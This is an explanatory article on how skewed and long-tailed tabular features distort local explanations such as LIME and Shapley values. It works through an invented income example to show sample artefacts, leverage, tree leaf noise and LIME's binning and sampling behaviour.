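# How skewed feature distributions affect local explanations of machine learning models

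## Skewed features and local explanations

A machine learning model for tabular data takes a row of numbers about one case, such as a loan applicant, and outputs a prediction. Each column of the table is a feature. Some features, such as adult height, are spread fairly evenly on both sides of their average. Many others, such as incomes, account balances, counts of hospital visits and concentrations in a blood test, have skewed distributions, with most values in a narrow range and a few far above it.

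A local explanation describes why a model made a particular prediction, such as why it gave one applicant a certain score. People use local explanations for models that are too complicated to interpret directly. Most methods compare the prediction with the model's outputs for other inputs. Skew interferes with this in two ways. It leaves the model with little data to learn from at the extremes, and it affects which other inputs a method compares and how it measures the distance between them.

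### What skewness measures

The skewness of a feature X with mean μ and standard deviation σ is its third standardised moment:

skewness = E[ ((X − μ) / σ)³ ]

Skewness is the average of the cubed distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Cubing keeps the sign of each distance and gives large distances much more weight. A value one standard deviation above the mean contributes 1 to the average, while a value ten standard deviations above it contributes 1,000. Skewness is positive when the far-off values lie to the right. A normal distribution has skewness 0 and an exponential distribution has skewness 2. Taking logarithms changes the skewness, often by a lot, but changing the unit doesn't, because the formula standardises the values.

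The tail is the range of extreme values where the density, the number of data points in a given stretch of the feature's range, is low. It has no standard boundary.

Low density also occurs in features with hardly any skewness. For example, a feature might be exactly zero in half of the rows and cluster around 10, with a standard deviation of 1, in the other half. Spending on a product that half the customers never buy could follow this pattern. The feature's skewness is about 0.06, close to the zero skewness of a symmetric distribution, but it has practically no data between 0 and 6.

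Another case is heaping, where reported values cluster at round figures. In the US Current Population Survey of March 1995, 71% of the answers on full-time earnings were multiples of $1,000. Such rounding changes each value only slightly and barely affects the skewness, but it makes the density jump up and down from one dollar to the next. *A statistical approach to address the problem of heaping in self-reported income* points out that the rounding is usually not random. To correct for it, the paper models the rounding and the underlying incomes together, using an income distribution that allows for extra zeros. A local explanation depends more on the density around the case being explained than on the distribution's overall shape, so a feature with low skewness can still cause problems.

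### The income example

The effects are easy to calculate for a single invented feature, an income that follows a log-normal distribution, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed. Economists often describe all but the very highest incomes this way. In this example, income is measured in multiples of the median, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.

| Quantity | Income (median = 1) |
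|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.51 |
| Median | 1 |
| Mean | 1.65 |
| Upper quartile | 1.96 |
| 99th percentile | 10.2 |
| Standard deviation | 2.16 |
| Skewness (no unit) | about 6.2 |

The mean and standard deviation are misleading here. About 69% of people earn less than the mean, and the value one standard deviation below it is −0.51, an income that nobody in this population can have.

In a sample of 1,000 people, the largest income is typically about 25. The ten or so people above the 99th percentile are therefore spread from 10.2 to 25, which is more than half of the range, while the 500 people between the quartiles fall within about 6% of it. About 256 people earn between 1 and 2 times the median, but only two or three earn between 10 and 11 times the median. Fewer than one such sample in five includes anyone who earns between 20 and 21 times the median.

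The skewness of a sample itself depends heavily on such people. Given the mean and standard deviation in the table, one person at 25 adds about 1.3 to the skewness of a sample of 1,000, while a person at the median adds almost nothing.

A model trained on these 1,000 people has only one or two examples with incomes near 25. If the person at 25 happened to default on a loan, a flexible model may predict a high risk for all incomes near 25, whereas training it on another 1,000 people from the same population would have produced a different prediction there. This is a sample artefact, a pattern that comes from the particular training sample and would not recur in a new one.

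### What a local explanation reports

Most local explanations of a prediction give each feature a number, called its attribution. The meaning of this number depends on the method.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model, usually linear, that approximates the complicated model near the case being explained. The simple model is called the surrogate, and its coefficients are the attributions. In LIME's simplest form, the attribution of income is the slope, or how fast the score changes as income changes around this applicant.

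Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payout among the players. Applied to a model, they give each feature an attribution, and the attributions add up exactly to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. The average comes from a set of reference rows that someone has to choose. SHAP is the best-known software for computing Shapley values.

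A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would have led to a different decision, rather than attributions. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been 1.3 instead of 1.1. The explanation is usually the nearest such input, so finding it requires a way to measure distance.

A gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, evaluated at the case being explained. It gives the effect of a tiny change in a feature, per unit of that feature's scale. The output of some models, such as decision trees, is constant almost everywhere and changes only in jumps, so their gradients are uninformative.

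LIME and SHAP values differ in meaning as well as in units. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) point out in *To trust or not to trust an explanation* that the two methods define importance differently. In LIME, a feature is important if varying it around the case changes the output a lot, whereas in SHAP it is important if moving it from its background value to its actual value does so.

A toy score shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a lender's score depends on income alone. It climbs in a straight line from 0 at no income to 1 at twice the median, and stays at 1 from there on. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. For an applicant who earns 10 times the median:

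- The gradient is 0, because the score is flat at 10.
- A LIME surrogate that imitates the score only close to 10 also has slope 0.
- The Shapley value of income is 0.44, because the applicant scores 1 and the average score in the income example is 0.56.
- The counterfactual is an income just below 1, where the lender would refuse.

All of these are correct, so the difference between 0 and 0.44 does not mean that one of the methods has failed.

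Patel (2026) observes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that people read an attribution as a statement about a quantity, such as a person's age, although the method computes it on a representation of that quantity chosen earlier in the pipeline. Income can reach a model in dollars, as a logarithm, as a rank or as a bracket. Log income in the example has a skewness of 0, so whether a model receives a skewed feature may depend on a line of code that no one thought of as a decision about explanations.

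### Rare outcomes and changing data

Writers also call a data set skewed when one outcome is much rarer than the other. This is class imbalance, which concerns the outcome the model predicts rather than the distribution of an input feature. A bank's data can have equal numbers of defaulters and repayers and still have incomes with a skewness of 6.2, while data on a rare disease can have only symmetric features. In *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, Rai, He and colleagues (2025) varied the share of lung cancer patients in the training data from 50% down to the natural share of about 0.6%. At the natural share, the top-ten rankings from LIME and SHAP agreed with those from the balanced model in less than 10% of positions. This is evidence about the effect of a rare outcome and leaves open how a long-tailed feature affects explanations.

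Distribution shift is a change in the data after training. Suppose inflation doubles every income in the example and the model is not retrained. The skewness remains 6.2 because doubling only changes the scale, but about 5% of people now earn more than the old 99th percentile. Shift can therefore occur without any change in skewness. Skew can also cause problems in data that haven't shifted, but the two aggravate each other because a shift like this one moves more people into a range where the model had little training data.

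### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Many authors call this "fidelity". Usage varies, though. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual meaning and then apply the word to agreement with the true relationships in the data, which they also call data-alignment.

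In the pipeline they describe, the model can misrepresent the data, and the explainer can misrepresent the model. These errors are independent, and skew can cause either one.

The explainer can introduce an error even when the model has none. The lender's score is flat at an income of 10, but a linear surrogate fitted to the score at evenly spaced incomes from 0 to 20 rises by about 0.014 per median income, because the score's climb below 2 tilts the whole line. The explanation therefore assigns extra income a small positive effect at a point where it has none. A long tail makes this error more likely, because an interval that is small relative to the full range can contain nearly everyone.

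The other error can arise from the person with an income of 25 who defaulted. A flexible model may have learned to lower the score around that income. A new applicant who earns 24 then gets a poor score, and a faithful explanation gives income a negative attribution. This attribution is accurate and useful to someone debugging the model, but a claim that very high earners tend to default would rest on one person.

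Researchers commonly treat explanations of a model as findings about the world. Ragodos and colleagues reviewed more than 700 business papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME, and found 150 that used them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data, typically that some factor raises or lowers an outcome or matters more than another. The team then tested such conclusions on simulated data with a linear relationship, one of the easiest cases. The explanations typically failed to match the true effects, even in sign. This happened even when the model predicted well and the features were independent.

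Part of the reason is that SHAP attributions reflect the effect of a feature differing from its mean, so a negative attribution for income can simply mean that this person earns less than average. Ragodos and colleagues also name correlated features, the explainers' settings and the model's predictive performance as causes. Skew plausibly contributes through predictive performance, since a model may predict well overall but badly in the tail. This is an inference from their list, and their result does not establish it.

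This worry predates these methods. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts how the statistician Leo Breiman saw people use logistic regressions to judge which variables were causally relevant, although the regressions were far too simple for the process behind the data. The paper notes that a variable's importance in an inaccurate model need not reflect its importance in the true process. A model can therefore mislead by being too rigid as well as by overfitting the sample.

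Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, go further and argue that even a perfect model with a perfect explanation would not establish how the world works. Reliability measures how well predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither tests whether the model has captured the mechanism that produces the outcomes, and a model can predict them accurately without doing so. The explanation can therefore offer only a hypothesis, which needs support from theory or independent evidence. This seems right for claims about causes and mechanisms, and it applies whether or not the features are skewed.

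Skew causes trouble well before that point, because the model may be unreliable where the explanation applies. Suppose a model is right for 50% of the top 1% of earners and 95% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 94.55%. In a test on 1,000 people, the lower accuracy for top earners adds between four and five errors on average, which would be easy to miss. Yet the explanations for those earners describe predictions that are no more accurate than a coin toss.

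An odd attribution in the tail could come from either of the two errors. An analyst can check the explainer using only the model, by feeding it a series of incomes around 10 and seeing how the score changes. Checking the model requires real outcomes for people who earn that much, and a dataset needs about 10,000 rows to include a hundred people above the 99th percentile.

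## How skew leads models to fit accidents of the sample

A model trained on the 1,000 people in the income example learns about incomes above 10.2 from only about ten of them. How much those few people affect its predictions depends on the kind of model. To separate real effects from accidents, suppose 30% of people default on their loans whatever they earn. Income then has no effect on risk, so any effect a model finds is a sample artefact.

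### Linear models

A linear model predicts risk from income with a straight line. Some people pull the line towards their own outcome more strongly than others, and leverage measures how strongly:

h = 1/n + (x − mean)² / Σ(x − mean)²

Here n is the number of people, x is one person's income, and the sum runs over everyone in the sample. The leverage h is how much the prediction for a person changes when that person's own outcome changes by 1, in this case from repaying to defaulting. For a line with an intercept and a slope, the leverages always add up to 2, so the average among 1,000 people is 0.002.

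For the person at 25, the squared distance from the mean is about 545 and the sum is about 4,670. The leverage is therefore 0.001 + 0.117, or about 0.12, about 60 times the average. If this person defaults instead of repaying, the predicted risk rises by 12 percentage points at an income of 25 and by 24 points at an income of 50. A default by someone with the median income changes the prediction at 25 by only 0.2 points. If the model uses the logarithm of income, the leverage of the person at 25 falls to about 0.011.

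The other high earners also affect the slope. The top 1% of the income distribution account for about 49% of the expected sum of squared distances, so they supply about half of the information that determines the slope. With log income, they supply about 7%.

Leverage is calculated without using outcomes, so high leverage is not in itself an error. If risk follows a straight line, people with extreme incomes make the estimated slope more precise, but predictions are still least reliable at the highest incomes. Their standard error, roughly how far they typically fall from the truth across repeated samples, is about 16 points at an income of 25 and 1.5 points at the median. If the true relationship is curved, a few high earners can also tilt the fitted line for everyone else.

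Logistic regression, the usual linear model for defaults, weights each person by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk, so an extreme income has less influence when p is close to 0 or 1.

### Trees and boosted trees

A decision tree repeatedly splits people into two groups, for example those above and below some income. For each person, the tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in that person's final group, called a leaf.

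A tree's splits depend only on the order of the incomes. Taking logarithms keeps the order, so the tree can form exactly the same groups of training rows. A small difference remains for new applicants, because most software puts the threshold halfway between two neighbouring values, and these are far apart only in the tail. If the two highest earners have incomes of 15 and 25, the halfway point is 20 on the original scale but 19.4 after a log transform, so an applicant who earns 19.7 lands in a different leaf depending on the scale.

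Trees therefore avoid the leverage problem, but the shortage of data still affects them. A leaf's average has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the true rate and m is the number of rows in the leaf. If the true rate is 30%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points for a leaf of 10 rows and about 3 for a leaf of 250. A leaf of 10 rows will have an observed default rate of 10% or less, or of 50% or more, in roughly three samples out of ten.

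This would be just as true of a feature without skew, since any feature has a top ten, but skew makes the leaf cover more of the scale. In the income example, the top ten people occupy more than half of the range. If the same 1,000 people had incomes spread evenly from 0 to 25, the top ten would occupy only about the last 0.25. An accidental value in the tail leaf of a skewed feature therefore applies to a wide range of incomes. It also applies to every income above that range, because a tree's prediction is constant after the last split. Someone who earns 250 times the median gets the same prediction as someone who earns 25 times the median, if nothing else about them differs.

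The way trees choose their splits offers little protection. A common rule picks the split that most reduces the squared error, and the reduction is:

(m₁ × m₂ / n) × (difference between the two groups' averages)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the sizes of the groups. Separating ten high earners whose default rate happens to be 30 points above everyone else's reduces the error by 0.89. A split at the median does equally well if the two halves differ by only 6 points. Both differences are about two standard errors, so chance produces them about equally often. By this rule they are equally good splits, yet the first gives some people a prediction that is 30 points off, and the second misses by about 3 points in each half.

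A boosted model adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. It multiplies each tree's contribution by a learning rate, such as 0.1, to limit the effect of any single tree. But at that rate, 20 trees that make the same tail split together fit 88% of the accidental pattern. A random forest averages trees that it fits to random resamples of the data. About 37% of those resamples leave out the person at 25, which reduces the effect of that person's outcome but doesn't remove it.

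### Neural networks

People usually standardise features before training a neural network, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This changes a distribution's scale but not its shape. After standardisation, the middle half of earners lie between −0.53 and 0.15. That interval is 0.67 units wide, while the whole sample covers more than 11 units, so the middle half takes up about 6% of the range. In a sample of the same size from a normal distribution, it would take up about a fifth.

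Suppose now that risk does depend on income, and that its true curve is like the lender's score in the previous section, which climbs until income reaches twice the median and is flat after that. When income is standardised, the climb spans 0.93 units and the flat part more than 10. To fit this shape, the network has to learn a steep slope and a sharp corner in a small part of its input range.

Networks are slow to learn such shapes. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Numeric Stretch Transformation*, describe this as spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions before quickly varying ones. Any function can be written as a sum of slow and fast waves, and training reduces the error in the slow waves first. If training stops early, the network may therefore round off the corner and predict poorly for people with ordinary incomes. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier work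 that found more of these fast waves in tabular data than in natural images.

Their own measurements show how unevenly targets change along real features. They standardised each numeric feature in 38 datasets, averaged the target at every distinct value, and calculated the slope between neighbouring values relative to the feature's average slope. If the target changed evenly, all the relative slopes would be 1 and their standard deviation would be 0. The standard deviation ranged from 0.47 to 20.15 across the datasets, with a median of around 1.1. In four image datasets, it was between 0.28 and 0.39.

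These figures are only loosely related to skew. The average at a single value may come from only one or two rows, and when two values are very close together, even random noise produces a steep slope between them. The measurements support the claim that tabular features are uneven, but they don't show how much of that unevenness comes from long tails.

In the tail, standardisation has the opposite effect. An accidental dip in risk between incomes of 15 and 25 stretches over 4.6 units, which makes it the kind of slow, smooth pattern that a network learns most easily. Extreme inputs also have a strong effect on training, because the adjustment that one row causes to a weight in the network's first layer is proportional to that row's input value. This value is 10.8 for the person at 25 and −0.3 for someone at the median, so for the same error signal, the first adjustment is 36 times as large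 as the second. But training minimises the total error, and a handful of tail rows contribute little to that. Which effect is stronger depends on the architecture and the training settings.

Networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind, eventually extrapolate in a straight line outside the range of the training data. Unlike a tree, they can therefore turn an accidental slope near 25 into an extreme prediction at 100.

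### Do trees really cope better with skewed data?

All this suggests that trees should have an advantage over networks when features are skewed. The best-known evidence comes from *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023), which compared 19 algorithms on 176 classification datasets and concluded that boosted trees handle skewed or heavy-tailed features much better than networks. In particular, boosted trees did better on datasets where some features were far more skewed than others.

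The correlations behind this conclusion are weak. Across datasets, the highest skewness of any feature had a correlation of −0.29 with the difference in prediction error between XGBoost, which uses boosted trees, and ResNet, a neural network. The correlation was −0.25 for CatBoost, which also uses boosted trees, against ResNet. The negative sign means the trees did relatively better as skewness increased, but a correlation of −0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation between datasets. By comparison, the number of rows had a correlation of 0.63 with the gap between the best network and the best boosted trees.

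McElfresh and colleagues also combined five dataset properties into a measure of "irregularity", and boosted trees did best on highly irregular datasets. Only one of the five properties, the variation in kurtosis between features, describes the tails of individual features. Two others are the skewness of the features' standard deviations and the skewness of their ranges, which are high when a few columns have a much larger scale than the rest. A dataset could score highly on both without having any skewed features, so irregularity is not a measure of feature skew.

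Some of the networks' disadvantage could also come from badly scaled inputs, because in the main experiments the researchers only filled in missing values and left any scaling to the algorithms. They later reran 13 algorithms on 36 hard datasets after quantile scaling, which spaces values by rank and so largely removes skew from continuous features. If skew were the main reason for ResNet's losses, this should have helped, but its average rank worsened slightly, from 9.9 to 10.4. The results of the other strong algorithms also barely changed.

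Similarly, when Ye and colleagues compared nine preprocessing methods on five kinds of network, mapping each feature to a normal distribution gave lower overall scores than plain standardisation for four of the five. Squeezing may still slow networks down, but undoing it doesn't reliably improve their predictions.

More recent work has not confirmed the 2023 finding. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of dataset properties on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 hand-picked datasets with more careful tuning and evaluation. After they corrected for the number of tests, no property reliably explained when networks beat trees. They also cite a 2025 study which found that the earlier conclusions depended heavily on the evaluation setup and disappeared under better protocols.

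This result is weaker evidence against an effect of skew than it may seem. With about 50 datasets and so many tests, only strong correlations can meet the threshold. The two that Herre and colleagues found in other comparisons both had a strength of 0.51 and only just met it. A correlation of 0.29, like the one from 2023, would almost certainly have fallen short. The researchers say that 51 datasets may be too few.

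One of the two surviving correlations involves the skewness of the features' entropies, which reflects whether a few columns are unusually varied or unusually uniform compared with the others. It comes from a comparison of conventional models with tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many other tables so that they can make predictions for a new table without the usual training. This skewness is again a property of the set of columns rather than of any one column, and it didn't help predict which type of model would perform better on a new dataset.

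Herre and colleagues describe boosted trees as still competitive, but report that deep learning and foundation models now dominate the benchmarks. Pretraining may give a model a sensible prior for how risk usually varies with a feature like income, but it can't supply outcomes for high earners missing from the table.

A more direct test would change the shape of the feature distributions and leave everything else the same. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) comes closer to this by comparing TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, with XGBoost on 49 datasets under several altered conditions. In a condition labelled as monotonic cubing, which would stretch the tails, XGBoost's average score stayed at 0.828, as expected of trees. TabPFN's fell slightly, from 0.854 to 0.848, but stayed higher than XGBoost's.

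The other conditions are harder to interpret. XGBoost's score dropped to 0.737 in a condition labelled as a rank transform, although a transform that preserves order should have little effect on tree models. Something besides the shape of the features probably changed; for example, the training and test rows may have been ranked separately. The comparison is therefore at best weak evidence about the effect of skew.

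All of these studies measure average performance over whole test sets, and errors in the top 1% barely affect that average. They therefore provide little evidence about whether trees or networks fit fewer accidents of the sample in the tail.

### A faithful explanation of an accident

Everyone in the earlier population has a 30% risk of default. If six of the ten people above 10.2 happened to default, a tree with a single split at 10.2 would predict a risk of 60% above the split and 30% below it.

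An applicant who earns 12 times the median asks why the bank considers her such a high risk. The model's average prediction is 30.3%, and the Shapley value of her income is about +30 points. A counterfactual explanation is that the model would predict a 30% risk if she earned just under 10.2 times the median. Both explanations are faithful to the model, but her true risk is 30%, and earning less would not reduce it.

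If two of the top ten in the sample had defaulted instead of six, the model would have predicted a 20% risk for the same applicant, and her income would have had a Shapley value of −10 points. In the explanation, her high income would have counted in her favour instead of against her, although neither she nor the population had changed.

If ten people each have a 30% risk of default, the chance that six or more default is about 5%. But real models use many features. With 20 irrelevant features, each with a tail leaf containing a different ten people, the chance that at least one leaf has six or more defaults is 62%. Because the training algorithm selects for groups with unusual outcomes, it is likely to use that leaf.

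The attribution of +30 points looks the same whether the leaf contains ten rows or a thousand. A bank can only tell these cases apart by looking at the training data, or by refitting the model on resampled data and checking whether the attribution stays about the same.

### Remedies during training

More data helps at any fixed income, but larger samples also tend to include more extreme incomes, so the highest earner will always have hardly any neighbours. With 10,000 people, about a hundred earn more than 10.2, and the standard error for a leaf containing all of them falls from 14 points to under 5. However, the largest income in a sample of 10,000 is typically around 45, and the person earning it has a leverage of about 0.04 in a linear model, or 200 times the average in that sample.

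A **minimum leaf size** prevents a tree from making any split that leaves too few rows in a leaf. The following table shows how this affects the top leaf in a sample of 1,000, if the true risk is 30%.

| Rows in the top leaf | Leaf starts at an income of about | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.2 | 14 points |
| 50 | 5.2 | 6 points |
| 100 | 3.6 | 5 points |
| 250 | 2.0 | 3 points |

The drawback is that the model can no longer distinguish between people in the same leaf. If the top 1% really had a risk of only 10%, a leaf of 50 rows would mix these 10 people with 40 others at 30% and predict 26% for all of them. An explanation would then show no difference in risk between incomes of 6 and 20, although the real difference is large.

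XGBoost limits leaf size with min_child_weight. When the outcome is binary, this setting is a minimum for the sum of p(1 − p) over the rows in a leaf, where p is each row's predicted risk, rather than a minimum number of rows. A value of 1 therefore allows leaves of about five rows if the predicted risk is 30%, but requires about a hundred rows if it is 1%.

Many libraries support monotonic constraints, which force predictions to move in only one direction as a feature increases. A bank could require that predicted risk never rise with income, which would rule out the leaf with six defaulters. The constraint would still permit a leaf with one defaulter, because that accident makes predicted risk fall as income rises.

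The constraint makes the errors one-sided. If the true risk is 30% everywhere and any leaf that would predict more than 30% reverts to 30%, the predictions for a ten-row tail leaf will average about 24% over many samples. The explanations will look more sensible because the bank has ruled out in advance any that show a high income raising risk. The constraint also hides real exceptions, such as a higher risk among the highest stated incomes if many of them are fraudulent.

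Regularisation penalises complicated or extreme fits. In boosted trees that minimise squared error, a common penalty λ multiplies the value of a leaf by m/(m + λ), where m is the number of rows in the leaf. With λ = 10, this halves the value of a ten-row leaf but reduces that of a 250-row leaf by only 4%. The penalty is therefore strongest where data are sparsest, which is desirable. But it shrinks real effects in the tail just as much as accidental ones. Later trees can also undo it by fitting the remaining error, so it works only together with a limit on the number of trees.

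In a linear model with one feature, the equivalent penalty shrinks the slope, but the person at 25 still has 36 times as much influence on it as someone at the median. In a neural network, penalties on large weights and early stopping both favour smoother functions. This can suppress a sharp accidental bend in the tail, but it also makes it harder to learn the steep changes among ordinary incomes, which most people have.

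Capping, or winsorising, replaces every value above some limit with the limit. If the bank caps income at the 99th percentile, the highest income falls from 25 to 10.2, and that person's leverage in the linear model drops from 0.12 to about 0.025. For a neural network, the middle half of earners take up 14% of the range instead of 6%. Capping changes little for a tree, except that it prevents further splits among the top ten earners.

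Ye and colleagues tested a softer form of capping, which rescales each feature and then bends extreme values smoothly towards a limit. It scored higher overall than standardisation for three of the five networks and lower for the other two. This suggests that capping is reasonable to try but may not improve results.

When incomes are capped at 10.2, the model receives the same input for incomes of 11 and 25, so no explanation can distinguish between them. An applicant who earns 25 receives an explanation of the prediction for someone who earns 10.2, and she has no way to know this unless the explanation mentions the cap. The cap also depends on the sample. With 1,000 people, the estimated 99th percentile typically varies by about 12% from one sample to the next, because it depends on the same few high earners whose influence the cap is meant to reduce.

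## How LIME samples and weights a skewed feature

To explain a prediction, LIME generates artificial rows from a few summary statistics it keeps for each feature, such as the mean, standard deviation and quartiles, rather than reusing the training rows. For a skewed feature like income, the mean and standard deviation describe the population badly, so the artificial rows can look very different from real people's data.

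### The algorithm

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016, and Ribeiro wrote its Python library. To explain the prediction for one applicant, the library goes through four steps:

1. It draws 5,000 perturbed points, which are artificial rows with a value for every feature. It draws each feature independently of the others. The first of the 5,000 is the applicant's own row.
2. It runs the model on every point.
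3. It gives each point a weight that falls with its distance from the applicant.
4. It fits the linear surrogate to the model's outputs, using these weights.

The surrogate's coefficients β are those that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's output for point i, πᵢ is the point's weight, and zᵢⱼ is feature j in the form the surrogate receives. The last term is a penalty that shrinks the coefficients. The library sets λ to 1, which makes little difference unless the weights are very small. The weights come from a kernel, a function that turns distance into weight:

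πᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2ν²)

where dᵢ is the distance from the applicant and ν is the kernel width. A point one width away has a weight of 0.61, a point two widths away 0.14, and a point three widths away 0.01. The default width is 0.75√p for p features, so it grows as the table gets wider.

The default settings in *lime tabular*, a copy of the LIME library's module for tables, divide each numeric feature into quartile bins for sampling. Users can turn the bins off and then choose to centre the samples on the applicant instead of the training mean.

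The R version of LIME is a port of the Python library, according to its manual, *Package ‘lime’* (2022), but the two differ in ways that matter for skewed features. Gruber, in *LIME and Sampling*, reports that the R version draws values uniformly within a bin, whereas the Python library draws them from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, reports that the R version's default kernel width is √p and that, as of July 2019, it applied no kernel when users chose Gower distance, a measure for tables that mix numbers and categories.

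### Quartile bins

When binning is on, the surrogate's input for income is 1 if the perturbed point is in the same bin as the applicant, and 0 otherwise. In the income example, the cuts are at 0.51, 1 and 1.96 times the median. The top bin runs from 1.96 to about 25 and covers 92% of the range. An applicant who earns twice the median and one who earns 25 times the median both get the label "income > 1.96", while applicants who earn 1.95 and 1.97 times the median get different labels.

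The library also offers deciles, but the top decile still covers about 86% of the range. The third option is to place the cuts using a small decision tree fitted to the outcomes. The tree could separate the tail from the rest, but it could also split on noise in the sample.

Counts with many zeros lose even more detail. If 80% of patients had no hospital visits last year, all three quartiles are zero. The library merges identical cuts, which leaves one bin for zero and one for everything above it. A patient with one visit and a patient with 40 then have the same value for this feature in the surrogate's input.

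To generate a perturbed income, the library first picks a bin at random, with probability equal to the bin's share of the training rows. It then draws a value from a normal distribution that has the mean and standard deviation of the training rows in that bin, cut off at the bin's edges. In the top bin, the mean is about 4.1 and the standard deviation about 3.1. Before the cut, the normal distribution's median is also about 4.1. The cut at 1.96 removes roughly the lowest quarter of the distribution, which raises the median of the draws to about 5.1, although the median income of real people in the bin is 3.2.

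| Income within the top bin | Real people | Python draws | R draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 to 3 | 46% | 15% | 5% |
| 3 to 5 | 33% | 33% | 9% |
| 5 to 10.2 | 17% | 48% | 23% |
| Above 10.2 | 4% | 3% | 64% |

The Python library puts too many points in the middle of the tail and hardly any at its end. About 1,250 of the 5,000 points fall in the top bin, and on average fewer than one of these is above 15. The explanation for the person with an income of 25 therefore depends almost entirely on how the model treats incomes below 15. The R version puts too many points at the end of the tail. Half of its top-bin draws are above 13.5, an income that only four or five people in 1,000 exceed.

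These figures follow from the sampling rules and the shape of the income distribution, so they hold whatever model someone is explaining.

### What the attribution of a bin means

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what the binned version computes. They prove that as the number of perturbed points grows, the coefficients approach values given by an explicit formula. For one feature, the formula amounts to a difference:

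attribution = average output for points in the applicant's bin − average output for points in the other bins

Both averages use the kernel weights. The formula uses no information about the applicant except her bins, so two applicants who share a bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from random variation in the draws, even if the model gives them very different predictions.

For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg show that the attribution of a feature is proportional to the model's own coefficient for it. This is reassuring, because a feature that the model ignores gets an attribution of zero. But the factor of proportionality differs between bins. It is the average perturbed value in the applicant's bin minus the average in the other bins. Suppose a model's output rises by exactly 1 for each additional median income:

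| Applicant's income | Average perturbed income in this bin | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.51 | 0.30 | −2.2 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.74 | −1.6 |
| 1 to 1.96 | 1.43 | −0.7 |
| Above 1.96 | 5.42 | +4.6 |

People in the third bin earn more than the median, and the model's prediction rises with income, yet their income gets a negative attribution. The top bin raises the average of the other bins so much that the third bin's 1.43 is low in comparison. With a symmetric feature, the attribution would be positive. Skew changes the sign here even though the model is linear, there are no sampling artefacts, and the surrogate works as designed.

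Garreau and von Luxburg note that attributions can change sign at the edge of a bin. In this example, when an applicant's income rises from 1.95 to 1.97, the model's output rises by 0.02, but the attribution of her income jumps from −0.7 to +4.6. LIME estimates the edge from the training sample. Their earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), found that using estimated instead of true quantiles makes practically no difference, except for a case at the edge of a bin. With 1,000 people in the sample, the upper quartile typically varies by about 0.08 from one sample to the next, so the sign of the attribution for an applicant at 1.95 could depend on which people were in the training data.

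The default version of LIME can also give a large attribution where the model is flat. The lender's score from the first section is flat at an income of 10, but binned LIME gives income an attribution of about +0.59 there, which is the average score in the top bin minus the average score in the other three. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes such an attribution as showing whether a value inside the bin has a positive or negative effect compared with a value outside it. The +0.59 is correct in that sense, but someone who wants to know whether a raise would help could easily misread it.

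### The kernel hardly matters with bins

When LIME bins the features, the squared distance between a perturbed point and the applicant is the number of features on which their bins differ. Incomes of 2 and 25 fall in the same bin, so the distance between them is 0. An income of 1.95 falls in a different bin, so it is as far from both as the lowest income is.

At the default width, a point that differs from the applicant on every feature has a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or 0.41, however many features there are. The furthest points therefore count almost half as much as the nearest. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75p) instead of 0.75√p, which would raise this minimum to 0.51. The discrepancy does not affect their proofs, which do not assume a particular width.

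If the model adds up separate effects of its features, the kernel width drops out of the formula in the limit of many points. Every income outside the applicant's bin gets the same reduction in weight, so no choice of width can make the comparison more local. The width matters when features interact, because it determines which combinations of the other features count most. In the default version, any locality along the income scale comes from the bins, and the bin in the tail covers almost the whole range.

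LIME can therefore almost completely miss a sample artefact that determines a prediction. The tree in the previous section had learned from six chance defaults that the risk was 60% above an income of 10.2 and 30% below it. Only about 3% of the Python library's top-bin draws lie above 10.2, so the average risk in the top bin is about 31%, and the attribution of income is about +1 point. An applicant who earns 12 and has a predicted risk of 60% gets the same explanation as one who earns 2.5 and has a predicted risk of 30%, even though the first applicant's higher prediction comes from the chance defaults.

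The surrogate's prediction for her is also about 31%. The library stores this number with the explanation, and comparing it with the model's 60% would reveal the problem.

With the R version's uniform draws, about 64% of the top-bin points lie above 10.2, so without distance weights the same tree would give both applicants an attribution of about +19 points. That would be too low for the applicant at 12 and far too high for the one at 2.5.

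### Sampling without bins

When a user turns binning off, the surrogate takes income itself as input, and its coefficient is a slope. According to *lime package*, the library's reference page, LIME generates the values by drawing from a standard normal distribution and rescaling the draws with the feature's training mean and standard deviation.

The perturbed incomes thus have a mean of 1.65 and a standard deviation of 2.16. About 22% of them are negative. The training data contain no negative incomes, so the model's outputs there depend on how it extrapolates. Of the 5,000 perturbed incomes, fewer than one is expected to exceed 10.2, compared with 50 in a sample of 5,000 real people. The largest perturbed income is typically around 9.5.

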